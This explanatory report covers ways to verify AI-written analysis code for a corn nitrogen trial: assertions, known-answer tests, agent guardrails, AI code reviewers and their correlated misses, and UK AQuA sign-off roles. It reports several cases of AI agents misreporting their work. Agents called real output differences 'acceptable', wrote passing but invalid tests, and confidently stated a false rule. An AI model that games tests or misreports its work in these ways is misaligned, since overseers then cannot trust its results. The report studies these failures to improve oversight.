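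Unit checks need a specific number from the trial plan. If the applicator recorded kilograms per hectare, the 240-pound strip would appear as 269. A check with an upper limit of 300 would miss the error, and an otherwise correct script would print 191 pounds. Fred Hutch's guide recommends finding such fixed facts in the documents that describe the data and asserting them throughout the analysis.

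None of these assertions would catch a join that gives each point exactly one rate if that rate is wrong. Suppose the applicator numbered the South field's strips from the west and the combine numbered them from the east. Every row count would be right, and an otherwise correct script would print 155 pounds. The known-answer test wouldn't catch this either, because the strip numbers in the made-up files match.

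Tracing one strip by hand can reveal the reversed numbering in South. The grower picks a strip, looks up its rate on the field map, averages its yields and compares both numbers with the table used for the curve fit. The strip has to be one of the outer two, because the middle strip keeps its correct rate when the numbering is reversed. Tracing the 240-pound strip also reveals the invented moisture value. Its wet yield averages 196.5 bushels, and the script's table still has that number. Corrected for the hand-measured moisture of 20 percent, the yield should be 196.5 × 80 / 84.5, or 186 bushels. Tracing the unfertilized strip reveals the filter, because half of its points are missing. Tracing the 180-pound strip in North would show nothing wrong after the join is corrected. It is best to start with the strips at the extremes and any that had trouble in the field.

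The grower can also build a reference result for the whole analysis. Fred Hutch's guide suggests writing a slow but obvious version of a calculation, or carefully checking a small part of the data, and comparing the results. Here the slow version is a spreadsheet with seven strip averages and a quadratic trendline. Each strip has the same number of points, so the spreadsheet should give the same 173 pounds as a correct script. This comparison exposes all three faults, unless whoever fills in the spreadsheet also enters 15.5 for the broken sensor. A mismatch doesn't show where the fault is, so the next step is to trace a strip.

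The reference for the formula can come from published agronomy. *Modeling Long-Term Corn Yield Response to Nitrogen Rate and Crop Rotation* (Puntel, Sawyer and colleagues, 2016) uses the same rule for the best rate as the nitrogen example, so a script that left out the corn price would not match that rule.

### Checks built into the agent's software

A grower is unlikely to write assertions for every analysis, so some researchers build them into the software that runs the agent's code. *Fail Loudly* (September 2026) began with an audit of DS-STAR, an agent that already checks its own plans and code repeatedly. Across three sets of data tasks, 580 runs scored zero, and 405 of those (70 percent) were the silent errors mentioned earlier. In one task, the agent had to put two top-five rankings side by side. It merged them without matching on rank, so it paired every entry in one ranking with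 every entry in the other and produced a well-formed table of 25 rows.

The researchers then built RADAR, which makes the agent submit each operation in a structured form that names the input tables and what to do with them. RADAR keeps a record of the columns, row counts and values in each table, and compares new operations with that record:

- If a query combines two tables of several rows without a matching condition, RADAR rejects it and asks for one, or for confirmation that the agent wants every combination.
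- If a query uses a column name that appears in none of its tables, RADAR rejects it.
- If a query filters a text column for a value that isn't there, RADAR rejects it only when it has a complete list of the column's values. With a complete list of "USA" and "Canada", it rejects a filter for "United States" and returns the two real values. After a partial preview it lets the filter through, because the value might appear further down.
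- If a filter or join returns no rows, RADAR sends back a diagnosis of the values and join columns. The agent decides what to do, since an empty result can be correct.

Both systems used DeepSeek-V4-Flash (Preview). Over 1,054 tasks, silent errors fell from 405 with DS-STAR to 289 with RADAR, and runs that delivered nothing fell from 84 to 24. The checks account for only part of this improvement. RADAR also explores the files more thoroughly before the analysis starts, which reduced silent errors at least as much as the checks did. Silent errors rose from 289 to 377 with the checks and their feedback switched off, and to 409 when the checks stayed on but the agent started with only basic file information.

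| Silent errors, as a share of delivered results | DS-STAR | RADAR |
|---|---|---|
| All types | 41.8% | 28.1% |
| Wrong transformation, such as a bad merge | 12.4% | 3.7% |
| Wrong scope or selection | 17.6% | 15.6% |

Errors of scope and selection probably fell least because RADAR can only detect conflicts between an operation and the data. If the question is about the USA and the agent filters for Canada, RADAR detects no conflict because Canada is in the table. By design, RADAR leaves the interpretation of the question to the model.

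The nitrogen script's faults would probably go undetected too. Its join has a matching column but needs more than one. Its filter tests a number, but RADAR's rule covers only text. RADAR would record the 12,500 rows and the gaps in the moisture column, but the agent would have to notice that they were wrong. The grower knows that the trial has 3,500 points and can put that number in an assertion.

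### What eight scientific projects found

*Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI* (Li, Rubinsteyn and colleagues), a July 2026 field report led by OpenAI, collects accounts of eight projects in which scientists used agents to repair, speed up or rewrite research software. Agents worked best when people could compare the result with an external reference, such as the output of the old program. In seven projects, people decided whether the work was correct, because the agents' own assessments were not reliable evidence that the work was finished. In the eighth, the agent had to make a program faster without changing a byte of its output, and it built and ran its own checks.

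Philip Ewels used an agent to replace 15 quality-control tools for genetic data with one program. Ewels checked the program by running it and the old tools on the same data and comparing their outputs, rather than reviewing the code line by line. The first version took days, and making it match the old tools took another month. The agent had usually detected the remaining small differences but called them "acceptable" or "scientifically valid". Small test files missed many unusual cases that appeared only in real data at realistic scale.

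Another team had agents rewrite STAR, a program that matches fragments of genetic sequence to a reference genome. The agents got stuck at about 90 percent agreement with the original because several bugs overlapped and each correction seemed to make the results worse. They made progress when the team had them follow individual fragments through both programs until the results diverged. A later trial inside a complete analysis pipeline revealed further errors, including an offset that doubled the reported average quality score.

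Andrew Bai and Andrew Ho's project shows how test data can hide a fault. They had an agent add sampling methods to a statistics package. These methods estimate how wide each parameter's plausible range is, then take larger steps for parameters with wider ranges. The code had this backwards. The first simulated test passed anyway, because all its parameters had similar ranges and an automatic adjustment to the step size compensated for the error. The fault appeared in another model, where one parameter's range was about nine times wider than the others. The tidy nitrogen trial hides the filter in much the same way.

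Bai and Ho found another fault by repeating a known-answer test hundreds of times. In this method, called simulation-based calibration, a program draws a true value at random, simulates data from it, runs the analysis and records where the true value ranks among the estimates. If the code is correct, every rank is equally likely. The averages that Bai and Ho had compared earlier looked fine, but the ranks for one parameter were lopsided.

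Close overall agreement can mislead too. In the same project, the first version of an extension produced predictions that had a correlation of 0.991 with the original's, but 11 of 14 coefficients had averages outside the tolerance. In the nitrogen trial, if the rates are in kilograms per hectare, the fitted yield for every strip is exactly right but the recommended rate is 18 pounds too high. The grower should therefore compare the recommended rate itself with the reference.

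Li and colleagues did not choose a representative sample. The contributors reported on their own projects, the report's leaders did not rerun most of the results, and OpenAI sells coding agents. Most of the projects also had an older program or earlier results to compare with. A grower analysing a new trial has to create something to compare with, which takes work.

### When the test itself is wrong

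A test covers only what its author thought to include. A grower who has never had a moisture sensor fail would not think to leave moisture blank in the simulated trial, so the script would pass even if it mishandled missing readings.

The problem gets worse when the model writes the tests. James Ferguson, a contributor to the OpenAI report, built a data-compression library with Claude Code. The agent kept substituting incorrect simplified methods, and it wrote plausible-looking tests that passed but were not valid. Ferguson caught these mistakes by reading the code at every step, which is evidence for reading code as well as testing it. In another project, a faulty check raised a false alarm, and the agents responded by changing code that hadn't caused it.

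Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, measured how often tests written by language models caught faults in 6,066 faulty programs, also written by language models. They counted a fault as triggered if a test made the faulty program give a different output from a correct one, and as detected if the test then reported the output as wrong. Depending on how the researchers selected the tests, the tests triggered 32 to 39 percent of the faults but detected only about 1 to 2 percent. The tests often triggered a fault but accepted the wrong output, because the expected output written into the test was also wrong.

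These faults were unusually hard to detect. The researchers started with 73,785 faulty programs, removed 43,272 whose faults almost any test could reveal, and kept only the hardest one for each task. They also used mostly small models, such as GPT-5-Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The low detection rate therefore doesn't apply to bugs in general, but it does show that a test can miss a fault even when its input is well chosen.

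Models are more likely to write a faulty test when they have seen faulty code. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, asked models to write tests for 318 pieces of Java code with known bugs. Some tests treated the bug as correct behaviour, so they passed on the faulty code and failed on the repaired version. These made up 3.84 percent of tests when the model had seen the faulty code and 0.46 percent when it had seen the repaired code. Tests that found the bug made up 2.98 percent when the model had seen the faulty code and 8.51 percent when it had seen the repaired code.

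Repaired code isn't available in practice, so Zhao and colleagues tried replacing the faulty code with the model's description of what it was meant to do. Tests that confirmed the bug fell to 2.69 percent, and tests that found it rose to 4.50 percent. Giving the model both the description and the code helped much less. The models date from 2025, but the remedy is easy to apply. The corrected stated approach existed before the code, so it can't have picked up the code's bugs. The grower can start a new conversation, provide that approach without the script, and ask for tests.

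Defenders of testing have a good reply to the original objection. The author of a known-answer test has to know the right answer, but doesn't have to imagine the fault. A grower who has never heard of a join will still see that 492 is wrong. The test data does need the same peculiarities as the real data, and the easiest way to get them is to copy the real files and replace only the yields, which preserves the repeated strip numbers and missing moisture readings. To write a wet yield for the strip with no moisture readings, the grower has to decide how wet the grain was, and so is likely to discover the broken sensor before running anything.

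This reply works only if the expected answer comes from somewhere other than the script. It also can't help when the person who writes the test shares the coder's mistaken convention.

### When a crop simulator can serve as a reference

A crop simulator calculates how a crop grows day by day from weather, soil and management. It can predict yield at any nitrogen rate, but it is much better at predicting yields than at predicting the best rate. This limits its use for checking the grower's 173 pounds.

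Puntel and colleagues tested the simulator APSIM against 16 years of field trials in central Iowa. Adjusting it to the site reduced its typical error from 19.6 to 12.3 percent for corn yield and from 44.5 to 36.6 percent for the best nitrogen rate. They classed any error of 30 percent or more as poor. On a best rate of 173 pounds, 36.6 percent is about 63 pounds, far more than the 16-pound error left in the nitrogen script. The best rate depends on the slope of the yield curve, so modest errors in yield can change it a lot. In the nitrogen trial, a ten-bushel error in one strip changed it by 18 pounds.

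APSIM did better on the long-term average. Over 16 years, its average best rate was within 40 to 50 kilograms per hectare (about 36 to 45 pounds an acre) of the observed one. A grower could therefore use it to help reject a result of 478 pounds, but not to choose between 173 and 189.

Even this assumes that the simulator's inputs describe the grower's field. Puntel and colleagues supplied daily weather, a soil profile, planting details and the type of hybrid, and started the simulation six years early so that the soil values could settle. They then adjusted the simulator using yield and soil-carbon measurements. Zhen, Miao and colleagues automated this adjustment for two other simulators in *Automatic calibration of DSSAT and APEX models for maize yield simulation* (January 2026). Both simulators estimated the best rate well overall, but with large errors in some places and years, and the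 researchers want more tests on working farms. Errors also differed by crop variety when Pinto and colleagues tested a newer version of APSIM on winter wheat. At the economic optimum rate, they reported errors of 18 percent for one variety and 32 percent for another.

An Iowa grower can use a simulator without setting one up. N-FACT is a free online tool that combines APSIM with results from farm trials, and it replaces an older nitrogen calculator, according to the Iowa Soybean Association's *4R nutrient stewardship event*. The trials resemble the one in the example. According to Baxter (2025), in *New tool helps find Goldilocks nitrogen level*, farmers need only a combine yield monitor and the ability to vary their nitrogen rate, and researchers compare yields from sections that received different amounts. The user enters details such as location, crop rotation, rainfall, soil nitrate,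 planting date and prices. The tool then gives "probability-based ranges" of the best rate, according to Iowa State University's *Iowa Nitrogen Initiative* page. If the code's result is well outside the range, that is a reason to look for a fault, but a result inside it is weak support because 156, 173 and 189 pounds could all fall within the same range.

A simulator is a weaker check if the model has already used it to improve its advice. In *Agri-SAGE* (Balasubramaniam, Charan and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposed a season's plan for maize in southern India, ran it in the APSIM simulator and revised it up to four times. Over ten simulated years, the best version averaged 9,262 kilograms per hectare, against 8,110 for the standard local advice. But the model had revised its plans to raise this simulated yield, so a high figure is not independent evidence that the plans would work.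 The researchers call APSIM a proxy and say that field trials are still needed. They also left input costs out of the goal, so a plan that scored well could still lose money.

A simulator may be most dependable as a source of data for a known-answer test. Puntel and colleagues ran APSIM at rates from 0 to 350 kilograms per hectare in steps of 5, and found the most profitable rate without fitting a curve. A grower's adviser could do the same, then give the script only the simulated yields at the trial's rates and see whether it finds nearly the same optimum. The simulator doesn't have to match the grower's field for this test, because the script only has to recover the simulator's answer. The simulated yields won't follow an exact quadratic, so the test would also show how far the choice of curve moves the recommended rate.

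## The case for review by another model, and whether its mistakes differ

Reading and testing code are both demanding for a grower. Supporters of model review argue that a second language model can do most of this work. It reads every line and doesn't get tired, and a short review costs cents and takes about a minute. It can also compare a written method with the code item by item, which is slow work for a person.

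For the nitrogen trial, the grower would give the second model the script and the corrected description of the approach, and ask it to list every line that departs from the approach or goes beyond it. The grower should also supply the data files so that the model can run the code and count rows.

### What 45 scientists thought of AI reviews

The best evidence for review by another model comes from *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026). In this study, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro reviewed 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The models could open the supplementary files and, for about three quarters of the papers, the code. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms, some from these reviews and some from the journals' human reviewers. On the average paper, 60.0 percent of GPT-5.2's criticisms were correct,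 significant and well supported, compared with 48.2 percent for the human reviewer the scientists rated best. The other two models did about as well as that reviewer.

Some of the most impressive criticisms came from reading code. One paper on brain disorders described checking its results with 1,000 random splits of the data. According to one of the scientists, GPT-5.2 read the paper's Python code and found only 68 fixed splits, one for each brain region. It also found that the paper claimed nine predictors but listed and used seven. Another paper, on a wearable health sensor, gave a sampling rate of up to 800 readings a second, but Gemini 3.0 Pro found a half-second delay in the code that limited the sensor to about two. The scientist who judged that criticism wrote that a human reviewer would not have opened the code to find it.

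These are mismatches between a written method and the code meant to implement it, so they are close to what the grower needs a reviewer to find. But Kim and colleagues mostly judged the models' criticisms, and a reviewer can make five good criticisms and still miss the error that matters. In a benchmark the team built afterwards, Claude Opus 4.7 raised only 39 percent of the human reviewers' criticisms that the scientists had rated highly. To find out how many errors a reviewer misses, researchers need work whose errors they already know.

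### How many known errors the models find

Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, tested the current Claude 5.5 models as reviewers of 90 patches, or proposed changes, to Django, a widely used program for building websites. AI agents wrote all the patches, and all passed the original tests, but stricter tests and a later check of the labels showed that 55 were wrong and 35 correct. Each reviewer received the problem report and the patch, and could read the whole program and run its own tests, but had no access to the official fix or the stricter tests. The researchers ran each model at three effort settings, which control how much work it does before giving a verdict.

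| Reviewer | Wrong patches turned away, of 55 (low, medium, high effort) | Correct patches turned away, of 35 | Average cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18, 29, 30 | 2, 2, 2 | 4¢, 9¢, 12¢ |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 19, 22, 28 | 2, 3, 3 | 2¢, 3¢, 5¢ |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12, 20, 27 | 2, 7, 4 | 0.2¢, 0.4¢, 0.8¢ |

Even the best setting accepted 45 percent of the wrong patches. False alarms were much rarer, so a reviewer's objection deserves more weight than its approval. Raising the effort setting helped every model, but Opus made almost all of its improvement between low and medium, while Sonnet and Haiku improved a lot between medium and high. High effort is therefore the better setting for a grower who uses a small, cheap model as the reviewer.

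The value of approval also depends on how much of the incoming work is wrong. If one patch in six is wrong, 83 percent are correct before any review, compared with 91 percent of those that Opus accepts at medium effort.

Two details make these results less bleak. All the wrong patches had already passed one set of tests, so the easy errors were gone. Shen and colleagues had a model classify the 55 patches, and it judged that for 32 of them the problem report didn't require the behaviour that the failing test checked. It judged that the report clearly required this behaviour for only six, and Opus at medium effort accepted one of those.

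The written comments were also more useful than the verdicts. In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, the reviewer described the defect and passed the patch anyway. A grower who reads only the verdict would miss these warnings.

Scientific code is closer to the nitrogen script than Django is. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026), GPT-5.6 Terra reviewed programs that Claude Haiku 4.5 had written for steps in research problems, and scientists' tests determined which programs were correct. In one reading, the reviewer flagged 61.7 percent of the faulty programs and 19.8 percent of the correct ones. Combining eight readings raised the share of faulty programs flagged to 72.8 percent, but it also raised the share of correct programs flagged to 36.0 percent.

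The wording of the request made a large difference. When the instructions presented the whole research problem as the task, the same reviewer flagged 87.7 percent of the faulty programs and 68.7 percent of the correct ones over eight readings. It sometimes objected that a program for one step did not solve the whole problem. The grower should therefore ask the reviewer whether this script carries out this approach, because asking more broadly whether the analysis is right for the farm invites objections to things the script was never meant to do.

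A November 2026 benchmark offers a second measure, though it tests the review of whole papers and not of code alone. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, inserted 357 errors into 30 recent papers in astrophysics and machine learning. The errors included wrong numbers, faulty equations, misreported citations and contradictions between sections. These are the detection rates on the astrophysics papers:

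| Model | One-sentence request for a review | Detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 61.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 53.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 37.3% |

The choice of model mattered most, and detailed instructions helped the two weaker reviewers a good deal. Tools also helped. With the same instructions, Claude Opus 4.7 found 79.1 percent of the numerical errors by reading alone and 91.1 percent when it could write and run its own checks. For a nitrogen trial, this favours a reviewer that can run the script and count the rows over one that only reads the text. For most of the twelve systems tested, fewer than 10 percent of the issues raised on clean copies were false.

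### When a second reviewer adds nothing

If one reviewer misses many errors, the obvious remedy is to add another. How much that helps depends on whether the two miss different things:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

Suppose each reviewer alone misses 20 percent of errors. If their misses are independent, the second also misses 20 percent of what got past the first, and together they miss 4 percent. If the second misses exactly what the first missed, it catches nothing new, and together they still miss 20 percent. If the second misses half of what got past the first, together they miss 10 percent.

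The same reasoning applies to a model that reviews another model's code. If neither model has learned a rule, the reviewer will pass a line that breaks the rule for the same reason that the first model wrote it.

In the counts from Shen and colleagues, Opus at medium effort accepted 26 of the 55 wrong patches, and Haiku at high effort accepted 28. If their misses had been independent, about 13 wrong patches would have been accepted by both models, but 21 were. Rejecting every patch that either model rejected would have caught 34 wrong patches, only five more than Opus caught alone. Both models come from Anthropic, so this is the kind of pair in which one would expect the most overlap.

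Asking the same model again may help even less, because it can make the same mistake on every run. When the researchers had Opus repeat 20 of its high-effort reviews, none of its verdicts changed.

Reviews by AI models from different companies can overlap too. Kim and colleagues compared every criticism in one review with every criticism in another review of the same paper. When the two reviewers were AI models from different companies, 21 percent of these pairs made the same point about the same thing, compared with 3 percent when both reviewers were human. Part of the gap arises because the AI reviews averaged four criticisms and the human ones nine, and two short lists of main points match more easily. Still, three AI reviewers together raised fewer than half of the specific criticisms that the human reviewers made.

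### Independent programs that fail together

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run on each input, and the system uses the majority answer. The system should be very reliable if the versions fail independently.

Knight and Leveson published the classic test of that condition in 1986, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with one another, then ran every program on a million random inputs. Six programs never failed, and the others were right on more than 99 percent of the inputs. But two or more programs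 failed on the same input much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some inputs eight failed at once. Knight and Leveson suspected that people tend to make the same mistakes on the hard parts of a problem, even when they work alone.

Some supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and the two researchers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The result has held up forty years later with AI agents in place of students. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to agents built on 23 models from several companies and had each write the program in three languages. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the entry test. Across a million inputs, the researchers counted 429 cases in which two or more programs failed together, compared with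 about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Changing the company or the programming language did not remove the overlap. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

Shared errors reduce the benefit of a second or third version but do not eliminate it. On average, a single program failed on 387 of the million inputs, while a group of three that took the majority answer failed on 131. About two thirds of the possible groups of three never failed.

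A grower can use this method for a few cents. The grower gives another company's model the stated approach and the data, but not the original script, and asks it to write its own. If one script prints 189 pounds and the other 173, either one has a fault or the approach left a choice open. The grower can see the disagreement without reading any code. If both print 173, that is weaker evidence that the figure is right, because both models may have misread an ambiguous line in the same way.

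Models' mistakes overlap more on knowledge questions than on programs. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. It reports that pairs agreed substantially even when both models were wrong. One closely related pair chose the same wrong answer in 97 percent of these cases, where random choice would give 33 percent. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more in their errors. More accurate models also agreed more, so the overlap may not shrink as models improve.

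In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent, so on about 14 percent of the questions the vote was wrong even though at least one model had the right answer. When one reviewer objects to a line in the nitrogen script and two approve it, the grower should look at the objection rather than count votes.

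### A model paired with a fixed check

An ordinary program may be a better partner for a model reviewer than a second model, because it fails for quite different reasons. Dong tested this on 280 small tables of scientific data, half of which contained one inserted fault. A fixed program, written in advance from the description of each table, flagged 92 of the 140 faulty tables. A model reviewer, reading each table four times, flagged 65. Together they flagged 112 and missed 28. If their misses had been independent, they would have missed about 26 together, so the overlap was close to chance. The misses of the two Claude models in the Django study overlapped far more than chance would predict.

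The model flagged some tables with mixed units or swapped columns that the program missed. But it flagged none of the 20 tables with duplicated rows and none of the 20 with one column's values shuffled. The faulty join in the nitrogen script produces duplicated rows, so the row-count assertion is a safer check there than having a model review only the joined table.

Fixed checks also miss some errors that a model can catch. In another of Dong's experiments, a program compared the numbers in a report with the results file and the log of the run. It flagged all 49 cases where these disagreed and none of the 25 where the same wrong number appeared in all three. The model flagged 23 of those 25, usually by working out the result from the code. The model also flagged 12 of 74 reports that were supposed to be clean, but eight of these objections identified real defects in how the researcher had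 built the test.

### Bugs that break a rule of the trade

Errors are most likely to get past two models when recognising them requires information that neither model has. Zietsman (2026) ran three small experiments on this, each using five short functions with one planted bug per function. The reviewer saw the code but no specification, and reviewed each function five times.

The first experiment used five textbook bugs, such as a list that loses its last page or a calendar that gets a leap year wrong. Claude found all of them in every run, which is unsurprising because these mistakes appear in many programming lessons.

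Zietsman's second experiment used bugs that were wrong only by the conventions of a particular trade. Claude caught three of them every time, perhaps because the code still contained hints, such as a suspicious fixed value of 365 days. In four of five runs, it caught a mistake in calculating a company's share dilution. In all five runs, it missed the error in a function that estimated interest rates between two dates along a straight line, where the bond market's convention is to use logarithms. Each time, it raised a concern about the order of the data instead and declared the function correct.

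The third experiment used five more conventions and four reviewers. The numbers are runs in which the reviewer caught the bug, out of five.

| Convention that the code broke | Claude | OpenAI Codex | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve fuel for jet and piston aircraft | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Start of the trading day for natural gas | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Order of diagnosis codes in a medical record | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
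| Check digit in a ship's registration number | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Calculation of an electricity bill | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

All four reviewers missed the medical rule, which forbids using a code for the cause of an injury, such as a fall, as the patient's main diagnosis. The failure on the fuel rule was worse. The code had swapped the reserve times for jet and piston aircraft, and in every run Claude stated the swapped times as the official rule. A grower who asked Claude for an explanation would have received a false one, stated confidently.

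These experiments can't give an error rate because they covered only 15 functions and Zietsman chose the bugs to test the idea. Automated tests caught every bug, but their author already knew where each one was and wrote the tests to target it, so the comparison favored testing. Small hints also changed the results. Amazon Q caught the natural-gas bug in all five runs until Zietsman removed an unused line that hinted at it.

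The experiments are better evidence of which kinds of bugs escape review than of how many do. The 15.5 percent moisture standard is in many public documents, so current models can probably recall it, but they can't learn one farm's habits that way. Suppose the planter had already put 30 pounds of nitrogen on every strip, and the rates table lists only what the applicator added later. An otherwise correct script would print 143 pounds, the right amount to add later. A grower who mistakes this for the season's total will apply 30 pounds too little and lose about $5,000 over the farm. No model can catch this problem unless someone has included the planter's nitrogen in its input.

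### What the second model needs

A model's review benefits most from a written specification, because it gives the reviewer something other than the code to check it against. Zietsman discovered this by accident in the first version of the second experiment, where a comment in each function stated the correct convention and the reviewer compared the code with the comment. The comments had to be removed before the test could measure what the model knew by itself.

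A vague specification helps a reviewing model much less than a precise one. Dong also tested reviewers on short general-purpose programs, and models from three groups missed 57 of the 110 faulty programs in every reading. Two models classified these misses and agreed that in 44 of them the written task did not determine the correct output.

Each of the three faults in the nitrogen script violates an instruction in the grower's stated approach, so a second model could find all three without knowing anything about corn. If the approach had no instruction about missing readings, the reviewer might accept the invented moisture values.

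The evidence for using a different model family is weaker, but the precaution takes almost no extra effort. In the fuel example, Gemini caught the problem in every run, while Claude and Codex always missed it. The results for Dong's scientific code are less clear. The model that had written the programs found far fewer faults in them than GPT-5.6 Terra did, but it also raised half as many false alarms, and it was a small model. The difference may have had little to do with reviewing its own work. Users should also check which model a product runs on. The version of Amazon Q in Zietsman's experiment ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a team that used it to check Claude's code would have been using the same model family under a different brand.

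Finally, someone has to decide what to do when the reviewing model flags a problem in the code. The scientists in Kim and colleagues' study judged 14 to 18 percent of the models' criticisms to be wrong or unclear, compared with 8 percent of those from the best human reviewers. They complained most often that the models' criticisms did not reflect what a field accepts as normal. For example, astronomers received a request from one model for observations that nobody could obtain. Another common mistake was to report that something was missing when the paper contained it. A model reviewing a farm's analysis might flag seven strips as too few for a firm conclusion, and a crop adviser can judge whether that objection should stop the decision or only widen the margin of error.

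The grower can settle many disputes about code without making a judgement, by asking the reviewer to demonstrate the fault. In the Django study, 216 of the 232 reviews that rejected a patch included a specific input and its output, or a command and its result. If the reviewer objects to the join, the grower can ask for the number of rows before and after it to see whether the table grew when it should not have.

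Asking another model to settle the dispute may not provide an independent check. One scientist in Kim and colleagues' study checked four criticisms of a paper's code by asking Claude whether they were true, even though one of the four had come from Claude.

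## The case for safeguarding the decision as well as the code

A script can pass every check described so far and still lead the grower to a bad decision. If the planter has already put down 30 pounds of nitrogen and the grower then applies the full 173 that the script recommends, the field gets 30 pounds too much, even if the code matches the approach line by line, gives the right answer on a known-answer test and passes review by two models. People who want to safeguard the decision conclude that reviewing code cannot show that an analysis is fit to act on. They still want the review, but they also want a named person to answer for the decision, a first step small enough that the grower can recover if it is wrong, and someone watching the crop.

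Unlike checking the code, watching the crop doesn't require anyone to guess the mistake in advance. Corn that is badly short of nitrogen turns yellow whether the cause was a faulty join or a misread question.

### Checking the plan and checking the purpose

The British government has had a system of this kind since 2015. The current version is the second edition of *The AQuA Book* (2025), guidance on analytical quality assurance from the Government Analysis Function, a network of analysts across UK departments. This edition added sections on "black box" models, including AI, according to the Government Actuary's Department's *How we wrote the AQuA Book* (2025).

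The Government Analysis Function distinguishes verification, which ensures that an analysis meets its design requirements, from validation, which ensures that it meets its users' needs in the setting where they will use it. Reading the nitrogen script against the stated approach is verification, and so is running it on made-up data. People who prefer reading and people who prefer testing therefore disagree only about how to do verification.

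To validate the 173 pounds, the grower has to ask whether the figure includes the nitrogen the planter applied, whether the applicator can deliver that rate, and whether $4.50 is a price the grower will get. These checks don't require Python, and a crop adviser could go through them in a phone call. A cooperative could send a draft recommendation to a few members and ask what each would do with it, to find out whether anyone would forget to count the planter's nitrogen. An advisory firm could ask the client to repeat the rate back as gallons of product for each field.

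### Who signs off

The AQuA Book assigns four roles. The commissioner requests the analysis and accepts it as fit for purpose. The analyst designs it, carries it out and does a first round of checks. The assurer reviews those checks and adds any that are missing. The approver scrutinises the work of the analyst and the assurer before anyone uses it.

One person is accountable for each role, so a language model can't hold a role. Whoever prompts the model is the analyst and answers for its code. In quick or simple work, one person may fill several roles, but the analyst and the assurer must always be different people. A grower who works alone therefore needs only one other person for such work, rather than three.

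| Role | One-person farm | Cooperative | Firm with two advisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioner | The grower | The members who will use the rate | The client |
| Analyst | The grower, using the model | A staff agronomist, using the model | The adviser who knows the farm |
| Assurer | A crop adviser | An agronomist from another branch | The other adviser |
| Approver | The grower | The head of agronomy | The other adviser |

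A second language model can help the assurer, but someone still has to put a name to the review.

An article in Precision Farming Dealer gives an idea of what an agronomist adds. Its writer asked ChatGPT how to plan seeding rates for a 2026 corn field, then checked each step against research and Michigan State University Extension recommendations. The steps were sound in outline. For the most productive zones, ChatGPT suggested 34,000 to 36,000 seeds. The writer added that the rate also depends on row spacing, hybrid, soil and position in the field, that recent research suggests profit falls significantly as rates rise, and that growers should work out their costs first. ChatGPT's answer lacked a budget, but a code reviewer would have found nothing to correct.

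A cooperative also risks repeating one error across hundreds of farms, because a single script may set the rates for all of them. The Government Analysis Function warns that people may use a shared model for purposes outside its scope, and asks the analyst to tell every user what the model is for. If a script was built on data from irrigated corn, the cooperative should state that limit in the same message as the rate, because a member with dry land might otherwise apply the rate there.

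### Matching the effort to the risk

Under the AQuA Book, someone must check every analysis, with effort in proportion to the analysis's complexity and possible effect. Risk combines the likelihood of an error with the damage it would do. When the risk is high, analysts should add checks or consider abandoning the work. They should accept a medium risk only if the commissioner agrees. An analysis needs more checking if it uses a new method or is the only basis for a decision.

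Civil servants can rarely change how much damage an error would do, so the guidance focuses on making errors less likely. A farmer can often reduce both the likelihood of an error and the damage it would do. Acting on the script that left out the corn price costs $49,000 over 500 acres, but only $2,450 on a 25-acre trial.

How far to go depends on whether the grower can undo the decision and how soon a mistake would show.

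| Decision | Can the grower undo it? | When would a large error show? | Suitable safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of trucks at harvest | Yes | The same day | Common sense |
| This week's irrigation | Not this run, but the next one | Days, with soil sensors | A limit on each run |
| Nitrogen rate | A shortage, partly; an excess, no | Weeks for a shortage; harvest or never for an excess | Split doses and check strips |
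| Spray product and date | No | Days to weeks | Product label and agronomist, before spraying |
| Seeding rate | Only by replanting | Weeks for a thin stand; harvest for profit | Trial strips |
| Forward sale of grain | Only at a cost | Months | Selling in several parts |
| Planting an orchard | Only at great cost | Years | A separate analysis by someone else |

Culling livestock would come below the orchard. Britain culled livestock on a huge scale in the 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic, relying partly on disputed models.

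The actuaries who advise the British government sort their AI work in a similar way, as Alderson describes in *Making artificial intelligence work professionally in the Government Actuary's Department (GAD)*. They ask how important the output is and how difficult a judgement they want from the AI, and they add evidence and human oversight as either increases. The nitrogen rate scores fairly low on difficulty and high on importance. A two-adviser firm could write both scores at the top of each job, send only the high-scoring jobs to the second adviser for a full review, and give the rest a brief look.

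### What the guidance asks of AI

The Government Analysis Function usually treats AI as a black box, a model whose internal workings cannot easily be seen or explained. The design of the analysis and the "validation of outputs by domain experts" matter more for such models. Analysts should consider automatic checks for unexpected behaviour, and the approver signs off that the team has dealt with the risks.

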